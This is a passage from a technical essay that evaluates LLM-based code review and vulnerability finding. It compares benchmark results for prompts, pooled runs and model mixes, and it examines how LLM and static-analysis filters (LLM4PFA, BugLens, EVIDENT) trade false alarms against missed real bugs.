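| Standard prompt | 57% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| Comprehensive prompt | 63% | 4.6 | $1.59 |
| A second agent improves the review | 60% | 3.6 | $3.62 |
| Three reviews merged into one | 61% | 3.9 | $6.31 |
| Five reviews merged into one | 62% | 4.1 | $9.77 |
| Three reviews by different models, merged | 60% | 3.4 | $6.24 |
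| One agent directs several helpers | 58% | 3.6 | $6.44 |

The comprehensive prompt gave the largest gain and slightly lowered the cost. Merging five reviews did almost as well for six times the price. Raising the reasoning effort also worked but was expensive. Luna rose from about 36% at its lowest setting to 57% at its highest, at 23 times the cost.

The gain from the prompt depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.8, the prompt produced a gain of about six percentage points and added only 10% to the cost. With Opus 5, it raised the number of comments per review from about six to ten, but the first five comments caught no more bugs than before. A prompt that helps an older model find more bugs may only make a newer one write more comments, so a team should repeat the comparison whenever it changes models.

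### When pooling several runs helps

If one run finds a particular bug with probability p, then at least one of k independent runs finds it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pooling therefore helps most with bugs that the model finds in some runs but not others. It adds little for bugs that the model finds in nearly every run, and nothing for bugs it never finds.

Imagine 100 bugs. Each run has a 90% chance of finding each of the first 30, a 30% chance of finding each of the next 30, and no chance of finding the other 40. On average, one run finds 36 bugs, four runs together find 53, and ten find 59. More runs can never find more than 60. A team that knew only the 36% average might assume every bug had a 36% chance of being found, and so expect four runs to find 83. To get past 60, the team would need a model that misses different bugs, or better information about the code.

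In PROBE, pooling the bugs found in several runs was good value. Five runs of Muse Spark 1.3 together found 26.7% of the known bugs, compared with 15.9% for an average run. The five runs cost about $820, at $164 per run, while GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort cost $1,185 and found 20.8%. The four extra Muse Spark runs found about 265 more known bugs for $656, or roughly $2.50 per additional bug.

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested pooling on security flaws. They work for AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, and they used 95 published vulnerabilities that AISLE's own systems had found in eight open-source projects. Ten small or inexpensive models each scanned the relevant files four times. A series of LLM reviews then filtered each scan's findings.

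The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities in four passes. Across all ten models, a single pass found on average 68% of what the same model found in four. One pass by each of the four leading models would find slightly more than Luna's four passes, 68 vulnerabilities on average. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 and cost $66, compared with $128 for Luna's four passes.

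All forty passes together still missed 11 vulnerabilities, nine of them in C code. In those passes, the models received a short briefing on the code's purpose and where untrusted data enters it. Without the briefing, they missed 16. The briefing therefore helped the models find a few bugs that repetition alone did not, but its effect on the average model was small and uncertain (2.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to 4.9). It also increased the number of distinct findings by a quarter.

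A team could not expect to match the recall of 65 out of 95 on its own repository, because Simecek and colleagues told the models which files to examine, between one and seven per vulnerability, and an AI system had already found every one of these flaws. The comparison between repeated and mixed passes is more useful, since both had these advantages.

Mixing models did not help in CRBugBench, where three reviews by different models caught slightly fewer bugs than three by GPT-5.6 Sol alone. This may be because another agent merged the reviews into a short list and could drop a bug that only one reviewer had noticed. HoF-Bench instead counted a vulnerability as found if any pass reported it.

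Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, conclude that a second model adds mostly false alarms. They combined the findings of Claude Haiku 4.5 with those of one other model at a time on 150 code changes, and F1 fell in every case. But the table behind this conclusion cannot be right. It lists Haiku's recall as 0.293 alone and 0.226 when combined with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but combining findings keeps everything Haiku found, so recall cannot fall. Swapping the precision and recall columns doesn't fix the table, because the combined recall would then be 0.627, more than the sum of the two models' separate recalls (0.541).

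The study's other figures suggest that the models differed quite often. All five models found something in 55 of the 150 changes, and none found anything in 19. In the remaining 76, at least one model succeeded where another failed. A second model could therefore help, though these figures don't show how many false alarms it would add.

Pooling collects false alarms as well as bugs. Dong's repeated readings nearly tripled recall without making the auditor noticeably better at telling buggy programs from correct ones. Keeping only the findings that several runs agree on raised precision in PROBE. Of the findings that all ten runs of Luna reported, 10.5% matched a known bug, compared with 7.0% of the findings from an average run. But this rule also discards the bugs that only one run found, which pooling is meant to catch.

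Reading the results is the larger expense. At ten minutes per finding, the 8,372 findings from an average Muse Spark run would take about 1,400 hours to read. Most teams that search this thoroughly will need a filter.

### Filters that rely on a language model's verdict

Du and colleagues tried several LLM filters on 433 warnings, 105 of which were real, using GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1. Developers and reviewers they interviewed at Tencent said that each warning takes 10 to 20 minutes to check by hand. An LLM filter took seconds or a couple of minutes and cost at most 12 cents.

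A simple prompt removed only 26% to 52% of the false alarms and kept 62% to 84% of the real bugs. The best filter was LLM4PFA, which Du and some of the same colleagues had built earlier. It uses static analysis to extract the conditions along the path to the suspected fault. An LLM agent then gathers the surrounding code and works out whether the program could follow that path. LLM4PFA removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept 75% to 88% of the real bugs, depending on the model.

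Losing even 12% of the real bugs can cost more than the filter saves. With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA removed about 308 false alarms and 13 real bugs. Checking those false alarms by hand would have taken between 51 and 103 hours, so the filter saved four to eight hours for each real bug it removed, or $400 to $800 at $100 an hour. If an escaped bug costs $5,000, a team would do better to read every warning, provided its reviewers recognise the real bugs.

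Du and colleagues suggest that the filter could replace one of Tencent's two rounds of manual review. They do not recommend leaving the decision entirely to it, noting that its recall is below the 90% that companies expect. They also report that an LLM's explanation cuts the time to check a warning from about ten minutes to three. A team could therefore keep every warning and still save most of the checking time. However, a convincing but wrong explanation may mislead the reviewer.

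LLM filters lost a larger share of real bugs in a test on Android device drivers, the parts of the operating system that control hardware. Li and colleagues collected 200 warnings from two static analysers, 40 of which were real bugs. They tested BugLens, which leads an LLM through a fixed series of reasoning steps, and Codex, which could search the whole source code of the kernel, the core of the operating system. With GPT-5.5, BugLens dismissed 14 of the 40 real bugs and Codex dismissed 18.

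Codex dismissed fewer real bugs when the researchers told it to prioritize avoiding missed bugs and to keep a warning when unsure. It dismissed 11 of the 40 real bugs instead of 18, though that is still more than a quarter. It removed 123 false alarms, only one fewer than before.

### Letting a static analyser decide

Li and colleagues built a filter called EVIDENT, in which the LLM writes a small C program, known as a harness, that sets up the objects a driver needs and then calls the suspicious part of the driver. A static analyser called Eva then examines the harness. Eva is sound, so if it rules out an error in the harness, no run of the harness can trigger that error. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if Eva rules out the reported error and the harness passes three checks.

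The audio-driver bug shows why the checks are necessary. The driver receives a 64-bit number from the user and rejects it if it is greater than 16. If an attacker sends −(2^32 − 17), or −4,294,967,279, the driver accepts it because it is less than 16. The driver then copies the number into a 32-bit variable, which keeps only the lowest 32 bits, and those bits represent 17. As a result, a loop writes to slots 1 to 16, but the array's slots are numbered from 0 to 15, so the last write falls outside the array.

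An LLM that judges the warning by reading the code can overlook the conversion and dismiss the bug. It can make the same mistake while writing the harness, by giving the input a plausible range such as 0 to 16. Eva would then prove that the harness never writes outside the array, but the proof would not apply to the real driver.

EVIDENT prevents this by letting the LLM decide where an input enters but not which values it can take. Each numeric input starts with every value its type allows. The first check compares this range with the range just before the driver's own code begins, and rejects the harness if any values are missing. With the full 64-bit range, Eva cannot rule out the bad write, so EVIDENT keeps the warning.

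The second check makes sure that Eva reaches the suspicious operation. In one harness, the LLM had built an object with the wrong layout, and the analysis stopped at an invalid read before reaching the suspicious operation, which was the only reason Eva raised no alarm there. The third check looks for gaps in the path described in the original warning. In another harness, the LLM had left out a link to a function, so the driver took a fallback route around part of that path. When a check fails, the LLM gets the details and tries to repair the harness. If it can't, the warning stays.

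| Model | Filter | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, told to avoid missed bugs | 123 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 | 17 |
| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 |
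| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 |

With each of the four models, EVIDENT dismissed 48.8% to 63.8% of the false alarms and none of the real bugs. With GPT-5.5, it left 25 more false alarms than BugLens but kept 14 more real bugs, which is fewer than two extra false alarms per extra bug. Its accuracy was still the lowest of the four GPT-5.5 filters, at 71.0%, because accuracy counts a remaining false alarm and a dismissed bug equally. EVIDENT cost about $0.50 per warning, less than half as much as Codex, but took around ten minutes, mostly for static analysis.

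Li and colleagues also removed parts of the design to see which mattered. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input values and no checks followed, the filter dismissed nine real bugs, eight of them because the model had chosen too narrow a range. When the inputs had their full range, still without the checks, the filter dismissed one real bug. With the checks and repairs added, it dismissed none.

In another test, GPT-5.5 saw the harness and Eva's results from the complete system and made the final decision itself. Despite having the right evidence, it dismissed four real bugs, and it dismissed slightly fewer false alarms than Eva had. In three cases it reasoned wrongly about how C handles integers, and in the fourth it overruled a correct alarm.

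### Why EVIDENT's checks are not a proof

Eva's proof about the harness applies to the driver only if the harness can reproduce every situation in which the driver would fail, and the three checks don't establish that. They check the range of each number separately, so they can miss an unwanted relationship between two numbers. The LLM also chooses which objects exist and how they connect, so it could leave out an arrangement that triggers the bug. The third check confirms that Eva reaches the important points on the path, but not that a single run visits them in order or carries the dangerous value from one to the next.

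The test results can't rule out such failures either. Even if the 40 bugs were independent, dismissing none of them would be compatible with a miss rate of about 7%. They were not very independent, since 39 came from one analyser's warnings about two groups of drivers. All four models were tested on the same 40 bugs, so their results don't count as tests on 160 separate bugs. Li and colleagues had also developed the checks on harnesses that another model wrote for the same 200 warnings, so the checks may work better on these warnings than on new ones.

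EVIDENT is still a much safer filter than the others in the test, and its mistakes should be easier to find because an engineer can open the harness, see what the LLM assumed and rerun the analysis. However, it leaves more warnings to read. With GPT-5.5, 98 of the 200 warnings remained, including 58 false alarms. These often remained because Eva was not precise enough to rule out an error, or had only a simplified model of a function that would have prevented it.

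### Dismissing a report only on evidence against it

A filter should dismiss a report only when it has evidence that the bug cannot occur. Failure to confirm the bug is much weaker evidence. It is like a clean report from a second checker, so the formula for the odds after a clean report applies. Suppose half of the reports are real, and a confirming agent confirms 60% of the real bugs and none of the false alarms. After a failed attempt, the odds of a real bug fall from 1 to 0.4, so 29% of the unconfirmed reports are real. The break-even probability for a bug that would cost $5,000 was 0.5%, so the team should read all the unconfirmed reports of such bugs.

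A filter therefore needs a third verdict for warnings it can neither confirm nor rule out, and it should keep those warnings. With GPT-5.4 mini, EVIDENT left 47 warnings undecided, and three of them were real bugs. Dismissing all 47 would have removed 44 more false alarms, or about 15 for each bug lost, which is too few to justify missing a serious vulnerability.

In the same test, every warning that the LLM filters left undecided was a real bug. Codex left one undecided with its normal instructions and four with the cautious ones, and BugLens left two undecided with GLM-5.1. Seven cases are too few to establish a pattern, and some may involve the same warning, but they are a good reason not to treat "uncertain" as "false". SBVUL does treat it that way, because it doesn't count uncertain statements as reports, and this may explain some of the recall that its filter lost.

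Good evidence against a bug covers every execution, or at least every execution under stated conditions. In one of the drivers, a function copies a user-chosen number of values into arrays with 18 slots, after rejecting any number above 18. Comparing the limit with the array size shows that the copy cannot overflow the arrays. GPT-5.4 mini, running in BugLens, identified this comparison as necessary but never completed it, whereas Eva used both numbers to rule out the error. Another warning was about code that runs only when a certain build option is on. The option was off, so the warning was false for that build, though it might be true for another. "The caller probably checks this" and "users would not normally enter such a value" are only guesses, and an attacker can make the second one false by entering such a value deliberately.

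Teams should also check a random sample of the findings the filter dismisses, since nobody would otherwise notice a lost bug. Simecek and colleagues rechecked 645 findings that their full series of reviews had rejected but a shorter one would have kept. Seventy, or 11%, correctly described a known vulnerability. At Tencent, between 4% and 7% of the warnings that LLM4PFA dismissed were real bugs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of dismissals are wrong, a team would have to check about 300 of them and find no real bugs.

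### Requiring a working demonstration

Some teams report a bug only after an agent has produced a test or an input that triggers it. The developer can then run that test or input to see the failure, and run it again to check the fix.

A demonstration can still mislead if it creates a situation that the program never allows. For example, a test might call an internal function directly and skip the check that its caller always performs. Nine of the false alarms that EVIDENT kept involved such missing checks. A convincing demonstration should start from something that a real user or attacker controls.

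The greater drawback is that many real bugs are hard to demonstrate. In PROBE, only 74% of the bugs that maintainers fixed could be triggered by a particular input alone. Others needed more, such as a specific environment. An agent that can only supply inputs could therefore demonstrate at most 74% of bugs like these. If the search finds 80% of the bugs, overall recall would be at most 59%. The true figure would be lower, because the agent will also fail to demonstrate some bugs that an input can trigger.

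One tool that Paina and colleagues tested, agentic-pbt, illustrates the tradeoff between precision and recall. It uses property-based testing, in which an agent states a rule that the code should always obey and a program generates inputs that might break it. On PROBE's Python repositories, using GPT-5.6 Luna, agentic-pbt made 97 reports, and 15.5% matched a bug that maintainers later fixed. Paina and colleagues' own method, which doesn't require a bug to be demonstrated, made 1,412 reports with the same model, and 6.7% matched. But agentic-pbt found only 0.9% of the known bugs, while their method found 6.1%. The tools differ in other ways, so the requirement to break a rule may not explain the whole gap.

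Trying to demonstrate bugs can also help models find them. The agents in CRBugBench seldom ran code, but Yang and colleagues describe bugs that Claude Opus 5 found by running it and that other models missed. In a change to GitExtensions, a graphical tool for managing code, Opus 5 installed the necessary development kit and showed that a required file was missing from the finished program. In a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, it ran the new code on nine archived web pages and found that it worked on only two.

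It makes sense to have an agent try to demonstrate the bug in every serious report, and to put the reports where it succeeds at the top of the list. The others should stay on the list, with a note of what the agent tried, until somebody finds evidence against them.
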